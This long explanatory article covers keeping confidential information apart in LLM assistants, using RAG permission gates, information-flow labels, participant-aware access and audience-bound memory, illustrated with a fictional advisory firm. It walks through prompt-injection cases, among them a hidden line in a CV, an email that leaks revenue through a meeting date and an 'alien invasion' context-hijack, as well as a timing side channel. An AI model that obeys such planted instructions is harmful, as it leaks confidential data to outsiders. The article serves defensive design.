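# Controlling which information a language model may combine within one context

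## Why information in one context is hard to keep apart

A large language model continues a text one word at a time. It computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Everything it receives for one response makes up its *context*: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents from a search, notes stored from earlier sessions, and the results of tools such as a calendar or a web browser. The model processes all of this together. A user who gives it two documents has no built-in way to prevent one from influencing how the model uses the other, so developers have had to look for other ways to keep information apart.

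For example, the staff of an advisory firm might share one assistant. The firm holds a plan for one company, Alder, to take over another, Birch. The plan sets out when Alder will bid and how much it will offer, and Dana and Lee may read it. The firm also holds Birch's accounts, which Omar and Lee may read, and a feed of public share prices, which anyone may read. File permissions work well enough when people open the files themselves, but they control much less once an assistant opens files for them and writes an answer from whatever it finds.

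Files usually reach the assistant through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues described in 2020. Software searches a document store and places the results in the context before the model answers. If Omar asks how Birch is doing, a search for "Birch" returns the accounts, but also Alder's plan, which is highly relevant to the search because it mentions Birch on every page. Unless someone has built a check into the search, the model will have both in its context when it answers Omar.

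### How a model draws on its context

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that today's language models build on. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. It does this partly through *attention*, an operation that takes in information from other tokens in the context while the transformer processes one token.

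It works by matching. For the token in hand the model computes a vector called a query, and for every token it can draw on it computes a key and a value. Multiplying the query with a key gives a score for how well the two match. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses those weights to average the values. For all tokens at once, this is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

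where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of each key. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. Long vectors tend to produce large scores, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ counteracts that.

Suppose the assistant is about to write the next word of a reply, and its context contains three items: the task, a public share price, and the secret price Alder plans to offer. Real items span many tokens, but this example treats each as one. Their scores, already divided by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2, 1 and 1.

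| Item | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Weight without the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Public price | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Secret | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | none |

The model adds three values together, with a weight of 0.58 for the task and 0.21 each for the public price and the secret. The last two weights are equal because the public price and the secret match the query equally well. The formula has no term for who may read each piece of information.

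Removing the secret also raises the weights of the other two items. An item that matches poorly still gets some weight, because $e$ to any finite power is positive. If the secret's score were −5, for example, its weight would drop to about 0.0007. Engineers can make the weight exactly zero with an attention mask, which sets the score to minus infinity.

The secret will not necessarily change the reply. The value with a weight of 0.21 may contain nothing relevant to the next word, and a small change in the probabilities often leaves the most likely word the same. Attention still makes it possible for the secret to affect the reply, which is usually harmless but is a problem for anyone who has promised a client that this cannot happen.

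### Influence by detour

The table shows a single weighted average, but each layer of a transformer computes several in parallel, in units called heads. The part of the original transformer that writes the output had six layers with eight heads each for this purpose, so it computed 48 averages for every token. A mid-sized model now has around a thousand heads. Each layer takes its input vectors from the layer before, so information can reach the answer in several steps.

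Suppose an engineer stops the model, in every layer, from drawing directly on the secret while it writes the answer. The context contains the secret, the public price, the task and the answer, in that order, and each token can otherwise draw on everything before it. When the model processes the public price in the first layer, it also draws on the secret, say with a weight of 0.3, so the vector for the public price now contains a trace of the secret. In the second layer, the model draws on the public price with a weight of 0.27 while writing the answer. About 0.08 of the secret's value (0.27 × 0.3) therefore reaches the answer, leaving aside how each layer transforms what passes through it. The secret can also reach the answer through the task, which comes after it too, and through the words of the answer already written, because the model appends each word to the context and draws on it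 when writing the next one.

Language models can give much of their attention to unrelated text, even when a marker separates it from the text they are processing. In an early measurement, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, tested 1.3-billion-parameter models that they had trained themselves. They joined two randomly chosen documents with an end-of-sequence marker, the first one 256 tokens long, and added up the attention weights that fell on the first document while the model processed the second. The share declined as the second document went on, but it still averaged 45 to 52 percent up to the 256th token. At that point the two documents are equally long, and a model that spread its attention evenly would also have given the first document half, so the marker did very little to reduce attention to the unrelated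 text.

These were small models even in 2024, and we cannot tell for certain from a share of attention whether answers were affected. But Zhao and colleagues found that models restricted during training to attending within one document at a time predicted unseen text better than models trained on randomly packed documents.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how unrelated text affects a model's answers. The researchers gave models sentences to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", and put an unrelated sentence in front. They then measured the logit of the correct word, which is the raw score the model assigns to a word before converting scores into probabilities. "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers and simulations lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital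 of Germany is Munich (2.6). In the attention heads they singled out, the logit fell mainly because the sentence to be completed contributed less to it, while the irrelevant words did little to lower it directly. Similarly, in the table above, adding the secret cut the weight of the task from 0.73 to 0.58.

Their experiments also give evidence for the detours. When they stopped a whole block of middle-layer heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the point of prediction, the correct word's logit rose by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' output with their output when the irrelevant text is absent recovered 41 to 90 percent of the loss. So most of the damage did not depend on these heads attending directly to the text at the point of prediction. Direct access still matters, though. A mask on about ten heads, which Kukreja and colleagues had picked for their part in the damage, recovered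 an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy over two arithmetic and two question-answering tests.

The main evaluation tested open models of about seven or eight billion parameters, and the distracting text was a sentence about computers rather than a trade secret. A frontier model may be much harder to distract. But better judgement about which text to use doesn't remove the routes by which other text in the context can affect the output, so it can't guarantee that the information stays separate.

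### Markers are conventions

Chat assistants divide their contexts using a chat template, a formatting rule that wraps each message in special tokens and labels it as coming from the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool. Text that a user types or a tool fetches can never become a genuine special token. In principle, this makes the source of every message easy to work out, and Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer transformer could do it reliably.

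In practice, models rely partly on the markers and partly on layout, wording and style. These cues agree in ordinary training data, so a model can do almost perfectly while relying on the wrong ones, and nothing in training pushes it towards the markers. When Edelman and colleagues made the cues disagree, every model they tested often misjudged who had written what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal states and likewise found that models assign a role to a text more by its style than by its tag.

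A heading such as "Confidential, not for Omar" is just more text in the context. It may change what the model writes, and usually will if the model is well trained, but it does not limit which parts of the context attention can reach.

The same weakness makes *prompt injection* possible. The term dates from 2022 and refers to text in the context, written by an outsider, that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and it does. Databases had a similar problem with commands disguised as data, which programmers fixed with queries that keep the two strictly separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, because internally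 a model only predicts the next token. An outsider could therefore deliberately cause a leak at the advisory firm that might otherwise have happened only by accident. For example, a web page with share prices could contain a sentence asking the assistant to add whatever it has on Birch.

### Four things the firm might want

"Keep Alder's plan separate" can mean at least four things, and a method that secures one of them may do nothing for another.

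The simplest way to keep information separate is to leave it out of the context. For example, Omar asks for a summary of Birch's year, and the firm wants Alder's plan left out. If the context contains neither the plan nor any note or earlier answer that drew on it, the model has no information from the plan to attend to.

But the plan may already be in the context, because Lee used the same conversation an hour ago, and Omar now asks what Birch is worth. The firm may require that the plan have no effect on the output. Suppose the plan is for Alder to offer 50 euros a share. If the assistant's valuation drifts towards 50 as a result, Omar's answer contains information about the plan even though it never mentions it. One can test for this by changing 50 to 70 in the plan, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the valuation moves.

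Computer scientists call the property at stake *non-interference*: changing a protected input changes nothing that a given observer can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*, for machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Their paper describes a system by its operations and outputs, as Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, explains. SRI, the research institute where the theory took shape, puts it in terms of two domains: one does not interfere with the other if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Military systems that hold several levels of secrets were an important application. A language model usually draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so the natural counterpart is that the probabilities stay put:

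$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{public text}, s) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{public text}, s')$$

for every possible answer and any two versions $s$ and $s'$ of the secret. This is a severe standard. A shift of a thousandth of a percent violates it, and a model that can attend to the secret gives no reason to expect exact equality.

Other requests require the assistant to use information without disclosing it. Omar asks whether he may buy Birch shares for his own account. The assistant should say no because of the takeover plan, but it must not reveal that reason. This is hard because Omar may infer most of what he would need to know from an unexplained refusal when he expected a routine yes.

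Programmers have known for fifty years that a system can reveal its inputs by what it doesn't do. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) shows this with a one-line program that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* starts out as something other than 0, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*.

Finally, Lee may read both confidential files, using the plan when working for Alder and the accounts when working on Birch. The firm does not want a bid for Birch that draws on Birch's confidential accounts. A system that checks only whether a person may read each file would not catch this, because the problem arises when Lee combines two files that are each permitted. A related difficulty is the inference problem, where someone can derive a protected fact from several items that are each permitted.

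### Labels and exceptions

Denning also worked out how a system could track such things by giving every object a security class. This is now called a *label*, and it records who may read a piece of data or how far its source is trusted. One rule sets which classes may flow into which others, and another sets the class of anything computed from several inputs. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a result that combines medical and financial information may flow only to places cleared for both.

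Under the combining rule, a person may read a document only if they may read all of its sources. Dana and Lee may read the plan, and Omar and Lee may read the accounts, so only Lee may read a memo based on both. To keep the memo from Lee as well, the firm needs a rule about the pair of files.

Language models create another problem for the scheme. For Denning, information flows from one place to another whenever it affects the value there. Since any earlier token may affect any later word, a cautious system has to give each answer the combined label of the whole context. If all three of the firm's files are in the context, only Lee may read the reply, even if it contains only yesterday's share price. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies, argues for enforcing these rules in software outside the model, which it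 treats as an untrusted component. It acknowledges that models mix all their inputs and describes telling the flows apart again as an open research problem.

Any workable system therefore needs exceptions. In Denning's lattice, information can flow into the highest class from any other class but never out of it. *Declassification* is an authorised exception that releases data its label would otherwise hold back. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar exception, in which sensitive data such as a person's location can leave the system after being anonymised or sanitised. At the firm, a compliance officer might approve the share price for Omar after checking that it matches the public feed. How far such an approval can be trusted depends on who gives it and what they can see at the time.

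### Five approaches and three disputes

Some designers would withhold Alder's plan from the model whenever Omar asks, because a model cannot reveal text it never received. Others would let the model read the plan, label its outputs, and have ordinary software decide which ones Omar may see. Designers can also block attention within the model so that the answer cannot draw on the plan directly or indirectly. Still others would train the model to judge which disclosures suit the setting, because fixed rules cannot cover every question Omar might ask. Where some influence is tolerable, designers can set a mathematical limit on how much any single document may change the answer.

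Experts in these methods still disagree on three points. The first is whether a model can have the plan in its context and be relied on not to reveal it. The second is whether rules about single files can prevent harm that arises only when Lee's two files are combined. The third is how many useful answers enforced separation prevents, how much money and patience it requires, and how it fails once a busy office has to work with it.

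## Withholding information before the model reads it

If neither Alder's plan nor anything derived from it is in the context when Omar asks a question, his answer meets the strict standard of non-interference. This is true regardless of how the model distributes its attention or what instructions an outsider has hidden in a web page, and the firm doesn't have to understand or change the model's internals.

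The approach also uses technology that companies already know how to run. Role-based access control grants permission by job, and attribute-based access control extends this to any recorded property of the person or the file, such as a team or a project. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a document assistant with an ordinary gate of this kind in front of the model. The gate permits or denies each document under a policy written by an accountable authority. It never reads the request, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The paper argues that a language model can't be trusted to decide who should receive a document, and it doesn't claim that the mechanism is new.

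There is some evidence that models filter information worse than simple rules do. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems, cites a filter that used AI to apply role permissions. Over 389 queries, it reached an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

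In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested how well an ordinary permission check works. They set up three fictional departments that shared one system, with 100 documents each, and had users in one department ask for another's documents. Without the check, 98 to 100 percent of these requests returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, such as impersonating another user or telling the system to ignore its rules. Without the check, 62 to 80 percent of these attempts returned forbidden passages, mostly because the system returned whatever matched the request. With the check, again none did. The documents were synthetic and the researchers were testing their own software, but the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation, because the check runs before the model does.

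### Where a pipeline can check permission

Before anyone asks a question, software in a RAG system cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software saves the passages and vectors in a database. At this point it should also copy the document's list of permitted readers onto every passage, so that later steps can check who may read it.

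When Omar asks how Birch is doing, the software turns his question into a vector too, and the database finds the passages with the most similar vectors, perhaps the top five. The software adds these to the context, and the model writes an answer. The firm can check Omar's permissions in the database query, on the search results, or on the finished answer. Checking his identity at login isn't enough. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, notes that permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the text.

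For a check in the query, Arceo and Narsing define the passages that a search may return as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the document collection, $q$ the question, $u$ the user, $\theta$ the minimum relevance and $P$ the permission policy. A passage has to meet both conditions. Alder's plan is an excellent match for Omar's question, but that can't make up for his lack of permission.

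Databases can enforce the second condition through *row-level security*, which limits each user's queries to the rows that user may see. Liu and colleagues report that it reduced leakage between tenants (separate customers or departments on one system) from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. These figures come from Budigi and Sirigiri (2026). Their paper, *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared a system that searched first and applied permissions in separate application code with a single database that did both in one query, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants.

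The 0.2 percent is two queries, which leaked because of faults that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated in the application code. A different assumption about faults would have produced a different percentage, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. The zero follows from the design, because the database filters out forbidden rows before it returns anything. But the query they print includes the permission condition, which a programmer could still forget to write. A row-level policy stored with the table avoids this, because the database adds the condition to every query. However, PostgreSQL, the database they used, exempts a table's owner by default, so the assistant shouldn't connect under the owner's account.

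The firm could instead search everything and discard the forbidden passages afterwards. This keeps them out of the context, but it can leave Omar with nothing. For example, all five results might come from the plan, while the accounts he is allowed to read rank sixth. Fetching extra results helps less as the database grows. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many results as they needed and measured recall, the share of relevant passages that made the top five after filtering. Recall was 1.0 with 100 passages in the database, 0.1 with 1,000, and 0.002 with 50,000. If the database applies the permission filter during the search, forbidden passages don't take up any of the five places.

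Liu and colleagues conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite a study by Rohith Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1 percent of basic queries. Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component handles the text, which would include a model that reorders search results. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when they filtered after the search, probably because they counted differently from Namboothiri, including only the passages that came back after filtering.

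Checking the finished answer is the weakest option because the model has already read the protected information and can express it in many ways. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated longer copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At the firm, a filter like this would catch a sentence copied from the plan but miss a paraphrase such as "I'd expect something around fifty".

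Whose computer runs the check also matters. Arceo and Narsing measured zero leakage in their tests even when the user's own application managed the conversation, as long as the application used the gated search. Because a tampered application could use the ungated search instead, they recommend managing the whole conversation on the server. This added about three seconds to each response in their tests, and the permission check itself added about 19 milliseconds.

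### What an early check can still give away

An assistant can reveal restricted information before it runs its main search. If Omar asks about "the Birch project" and the assistant asks whether he means the audit or the takeover, he learns that both exist. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on assistants that query company databases, recommends checking permissions before the assistant offers such a choice. The system should also check whether Omar may see the company he asked about, the data source, and each individual field, since a record he may open can contain a number he may not see.

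Hidden rows can also affect how long a query takes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) explains that databases typically enforce fine-grained permissions by running the query over all the data and removing the forbidden rows before returning the result. An attacker can use side channels, such as the running time, to find out whether a hidden row matched. The attacker can recover a hidden number exactly by repeatedly asking whether it lies above or below some value, halving the range each time. If Alder's offer is a whole number of euros from 1 to 128, seven such questions are enough. Omar would need to send precise queries and observe such signals, which an ordinary chat window may not let him do. Still, a determined user may learn something about the hidden rows even when there is zero leakage in the search results.

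All these checks also work only if the list of readers is correct and the software applies it. A mislabelled document can make the list wrong, and a fault can stop the software from applying it, as happened with confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### When several people will see the answer

In the examples so far, only the person asking reads the answer. *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone else will read it too. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd about the date and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue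 to Bob.

Alice was allowed to read every document the assistant used, so checking only her permissions would have allowed the search. A filter on the answer would have to recognise that an ordinary date contains a secret. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose adding a document to the context only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to read it. Bob has no access to the revenue figure, so it stays out of any draft addressed to him. Anyone copied in also needs permission, as does everyone who can open a shared document that the assistant helps to write.

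Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, had already expressed this rule mathematically. For a group of users $U$, the permitted part of a collection $D$ is

$$D_U = \{x \in D : U \subseteq \ell(x)\}$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the set of people who may read document $x$. When two groups join a conversation, only the documents that both groups could already use remain, so $D_{U \cup V} = D_U \cap D_V$. For the advisory firm, this gives:

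| People in the chat | Plan | Accounts | Public prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | no | yes |
| Omar | no | yes | yes |
| Dana and Omar | no | no | yes |
| Dana and Lee | yes | no | yes |
| Omar and Lee | no | yes | yes |
| Lee | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose Dana and Omar ask the assistant together what Birch is worth. The public prices are the only information they are both allowed to see, so the assistant can report Birch's share price and how it has moved, but not the profits or the planned offer. Each would get a fuller answer by asking alone, and no rule about a single chat can stop them from sharing those answers afterward.

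The firm can make exceptions. If Alice reviews her drafts before they go out, Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant ask for her consent before using something Bob can't read. This is declassification, and it works only if Alice knows what she is approving. She would learn much more from a notice that the draft uses Project X's revenue than from the draft itself. If the assistant sends emails without review, it has to leave out the document.

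Models can also learn confidential information through *fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model on a smaller collection. A model that has learned the plan this way may reveal it even if the search returns nothing. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the same rule to training, so that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. Only Lee may use a model trained on all three of the firm's sources. To give Dana, Omar and Lee the same model, the firm can train it only on public prices.

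Most companies would want something in between, with a useful set of documents and a reasonable number of users. They need to find a group of people and a group of documents where every person may read every document. Finding the largest such combination, measured by the number of person-document pairs, is computationally hard. But companies often protect many files with the same few lists of readers, and those lists make good starting points. Microsoft uses a method based on this idea in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

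### Separate models or separate searches

A firm could therefore give each group its own fine-tuned model, or give everyone the same public model and search only the documents that each group may read. Wutschitz and colleagues compared these options in 2023, using GPT-3. Both options satisfy non-interference because the answer depends only on the question, a publicly trained model and $D_U$, so changing a document outside $D_U$ cannot affect the answer.

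The researchers needed documents with realistic patterns of shared access, so they used scientific articles and treated the authors as users. One dataset contained 39,708 journal articles from the publisher Elsevier. The other contained arXiv preprints created after October 2021, to reduce the chance that GPT-3 had already seen them. The model received the first 10, 25 or 50 percent of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The researchers measured its *perplexity*, for which lower values are better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model seems to be choosing between at each step.

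Fine-tuning a separate model for every group was expensive, so they did this for only 50 randomly chosen abstracts. With the first 10 percent of each abstract as a prompt, the results were:

| Approach | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Public model without private documents | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Separate model for each group of authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
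| Search over the same group's articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

Searching did about as well as separate models on the journal articles and clearly better on the preprints. The model trained on everyone's articles, with no separation, did only slightly better than the public model on one dataset and worse on the other. This might only mean that fine-tuning GPT-3 on these articles worked badly. The last two approaches could also use the article whose abstract they had to complete, which made the task much easier than helping someone write about something new.

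A larger test removed that advantage. It covered 1,926 journal articles and 50,019 preprints whose authors had written other articles, and it limited the search to those other articles. At the same prompt length, perplexity fell from 10.9 to 9.71 on the journal articles and from 12.6 to 10.6 on the preprints. When the search used articles by a randomly chosen author instead, perplexity rose slightly above that of the public model. The benefit therefore came from relevant material the group was allowed to use, rather than from having more text in the context.

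We can't infer much from these perplexities about the size of the benefit with today's models, but the practical reasons for preferring search have not changed. Three employees can form seven groups, ten can form 1,023, and each group might need its own model. If Omar leaves the Birch team, he can no longer safely use any model trained on the accounts for a group that includes him. A search can apply the new list of readers the next time he asks a question.

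### Selecting what a task needs

The participant-aware rule is too strict when the assistant deals with outsiders, who aren't allowed to open any of the firm's files. If Dana asks the assistant to arrange a meeting with Birch's lawyers, it has to tell them when she is free, although they have no access to her calendar. Someone has to decide which information is appropriate for the task, and the lawyers shouldn't be able to influence that decision.

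*Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed AirGapAgent, an early design for withholding information in this way. It uses two language models, or two separate calls to the same one. The first receives the user's task and all the user's information, and selects only what the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and receives only that selection. The first model makes the selection before the outsider's first message and never receives anything the outsider writes. Even an outsider who completely fools the second model can therefore obtain at most what the first model selected. This is *context isolation*, which gives separate tasks, users or purposes separate contexts so that no single model call receives all the information. Later designs also confine text from outsiders to a separate, quarantined model.

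Their experiments used 20 fictional people, each with 26 pieces of information such as a phone number, medications and religious beliefs. The assistant had to complete tasks such as booking a restaurant table or answering a recruiter's questions. Some outsiders invented circumstances that made disclosure seem appropriate, which the researchers call context hijacking. One claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. An assistant based on Gemini Ultra, with all the data in its context, protected 94 percent of the information it should have withheld when the questions were ordinary, but only 45 percent under attack. AirGapAgent protected 97 percent under the same attack.

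The alien story may work less well on newer models, but AirGapAgent's protection depends on how well the first model selects information, not on whether the second model detects a trick. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share in each task. The researchers checked the labels by hand, but they still allowed a recruiter to learn someone's holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer might need them to schedule shifts.

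Selecting too little information also causes problems, because a doctor's office may reasonably need something the original task didn't mention. In that case, AirGapAgent can ask the user whether to release it. An outsider can still influence the decision by making a request sound plausible, but has to persuade the user rather than the model.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a model to select the information because, they argue, nobody can write fixed rules for every task and kind of data. *Privacy Conductor* rejects this use of a model. The firm can use both fixed rules and a model. A fixed rule keeps the plan out of anything sent to Birch's lawyers, and a model then chooses which parts of Dana's calendar the lawyers need. If the model makes a mistake, it might reveal her dentist appointment, but not Alder's offer.

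### Memories that keep their audience

An assistant with long-term memory can carry information from one conversation to another even if it keeps the documents separate. Suppose Lee's personal assistant takes part in his chats. In a private chat, Dana mentions that Alder's board meets on Thursday, and the assistant saves this. When Omar later asks it about Thursday, a search of its memory finds Dana's remark.

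Sibo Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, an August 2026 paper, proposes giving every memory an *audience*, the set of people present when the assistant recorded it. A memory may enter a later context only if everyone now present belongs to that audience:

$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m)$$

where $V(C)$ is the set of people who can see conversation turn $C$, and $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$ is the audience of memory $m$. Dana's remark has the audience Lee and Dana, so the assistant can't use it in a chat with Omar or in a group chat with both of them. If she had made it in the group chat, the assistant could use it later with Omar alone, because he has already heard it. Keeping a separate memory for each chat would lose this.

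Liu proves four properties of the rule. A memory never reaches anyone outside its audience, and removing people from a group of viewers never reduces the memories that can be used. If the software can't tell who is present, it treats the viewers as the general public and admits only public memories. An outsider who plants a false memory can't spread it beyond the people in the original conversation, because a memory's text doesn't affect who is in its audience. The false memory can still mislead those people, including Lee.

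No forbidden memory entered the context in any of 79 synthetic scenarios. As Liu acknowledges, this follows from the rule, so the test mainly confirms that the software applied it. A September follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), tested whether the rule also withholds memories the assistant is allowed to use. Across 10,000 artificial conversation histories, two systems that followed the rule assembled 200,000 contexts without a forbidden item. A search that ignored audiences put at least one forbidden item into 82 percent of its contexts.

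The rule also improved the search, which retrieved 97 percent of the relevant memories that the audience was entitled to see, compared with 67 percent for the search that ignored audiences and 74 percent for separate memories per conversation. Without the rule, similar facts about other people competed for the five available places. Filtering after the search did equally well here, unlike in Arceo and Narsing's large database, because the filter examined 20 results and there were only eight competing facts. The histories came from the study's own generator, and facts about different people may compete less in real conversations.

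Summaries of several conversations follow the same combining rule as Denning's labels. If the assistant merges a note from Lee's chat with Dana and one from his chat with Omar, only Lee may see the result. Keeping two separate summaries would let Dana and Omar each see the one from their own chat. If the software has no record of which conversations the material came from, the stricter course is not to create the summary, or at least not to use it with anyone but Lee.

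Forbidden text can have a small influence even when it never enters the context. Keyword searches commonly give more weight to rare words, and the systems in the follow-up counted rarity across all memories, including those that the current audience may not see. Dana's private remarks could therefore slightly alter which permitted memories rank highest. Liu excludes this effect from the guarantee and suggests keeping separate word counts for each audience. Misidentifying a user would do much more damage. If the software links Omar's phone number to Dana, it will give him her memories even though it applies the rule correctly.

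### One-way separation

Separation can restrict information more in one direction than in the other. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI's January 2026 announcement, describes a health section that stores health chats, files, connected apps and memories separately from the rest of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, a health conversation may use context from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, but ordinary chats can't access anything in Health.

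The same pattern appears in the *Bell–LaPadula model*, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for military computers. It ranks people and files by level of secrecy. A user may read files at their own level or below, so someone cleared for secret files can also read unclassified ones but not top secret ones. But while working at the secret level, that person may not write to an unclassified file. Without this rule, a program running at the secret level could copy what it read into a file open to everyone.

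In ChatGPT Health, the health section is the higher level and ordinary chats are the lower one. A health conversation about poor sleep may use information from an ordinary chat about a new job. If the assistant saved "sleeps badly, considering medication" in its ordinary memory, later chats about work could use that information. According to OpenAI's launch description, ordinary chats can't read Health, and Health's information and memories never flow back into them.

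The advisory firm could use the same arrangement for the plan and the public prices, so that conversations about the takeover could use the prices but conversations about the prices could never use the plan. The arrangement wouldn't work for the plan and Birch's accounts, because neither is simply more secret than the other. Letting takeover conversations read the accounts would give Alder's advisers information that the firm must keep from them. Bell and LaPadula handled this by adding categories to the levels, so that a user needs clearance for every category a file belongs to. Lee has clearance for both clients' categories, so the firm would still have to open a separate conversation for each client and limit what each conversation can read.

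OpenAI wrote its description for the launch, when only a small group of early users had access, and it can change the product at any time. The description therefore doesn't establish that the one-way rule still applies in October 2026, or how reliably the software has enforced it. Even if the rule works exactly as OpenAI described, the protection depends on where a user writes something. ChatGPT suggests moving health-related conversations into Health, but if a user mentions a diagnosis in an ordinary chat and stays there, the rule doesn't protect that information.

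## Labelling information and controlling where it may go

Withholding documents works well when it is clear, before the software searches, who will read the answer, but often it isn't. Lee may ask for a note today and decide next week who should get it. Other work needs both clients' files at once. For example, the firm has to check whether it can properly go on advising both Alder and Birch, and Lee can't do that without comparing the plan with the accounts.

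Another approach, *information-flow control*, lets the model read everything the user may read but controls where the results go. Every document carries a label, which the software passes on to whatever the model writes. Ordinary code then compares the label with the recipient before releasing anything. This approach applies Denning's scheme to language models.

Its main advantage is that the code doesn't need to understand the text. Even if a hidden instruction fools the model completely, the model can only request a forbidden email, which the code refuses to send. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that training a model to resist such instructions, or filtering suspicious text, gives no firm guarantee. Lee can also read and draft freely, because the restrictions apply only when text is about to be sent somewhere.

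Many organisations already have the labels they need. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) mentions email servers that mark outside mail as external and document systems that record who may open a file. The paper suggests giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label, so that a missing label blocks a release.

### How labels combine

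The labels form a *lattice*. Some labels are stricter than others, and for any two labels there is one that is at least as strict as both and no stricter than it has to be. A text based on two sources gets that label. If the labels are sets of permitted readers, taking people out of a set makes it stricter, and the combined label contains the people who are in both:

$$\ell(\text{text}) = \ell(\text{source}_1) \cap \ell(\text{source}_2)$$

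Only Lee may read a text that draws on both Alder's plan and Birch's accounts, because only Lee may read both sources. Adding public share prices doesn't change who may read the text, because everyone may read them. If two sources have no reader in common, the software can't release a text that draws on both to anybody.

The combined label is the same whatever order the sources come in, and using a source twice doesn't change it. The software therefore needs to store only each text's current label to work out the next one.

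A label can also record whether outsiders could have written or altered a text. Here too the software takes the cautious view, and a text with one untrusted source is untrusted. With both kinds of label, the firm's files combine like this:

| Text | Permitted readers | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's plan | Dana, Lee | yes |
| Birch's accounts | Omar, Lee | yes |
| Web page with share prices | everyone | no |
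| Memo from the plan and the accounts | Lee | yes |
| Memo from the plan and the web page | Dana, Lee | no |
| Memo from all three | Lee | no |

A document can have more than one label. Costa and colleagues let each field in a tool's result have its own label, so all staff could be allowed to see a meeting's time but not its title.

### The check before an email leaves

To send an email, a language model writes a structured request that names a tool, such as "send email", and fills in the recipient and the message. The software around the model decides whether to run the tool, then adds the result to the context so that the model can choose its next step. A system that works through a task this way is called an *agent*.

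Before the software sends a message, it compares two sets of people. If $S$ is the set of people who may read the message and $R$ is the set of people who will receive it, the software sends it only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

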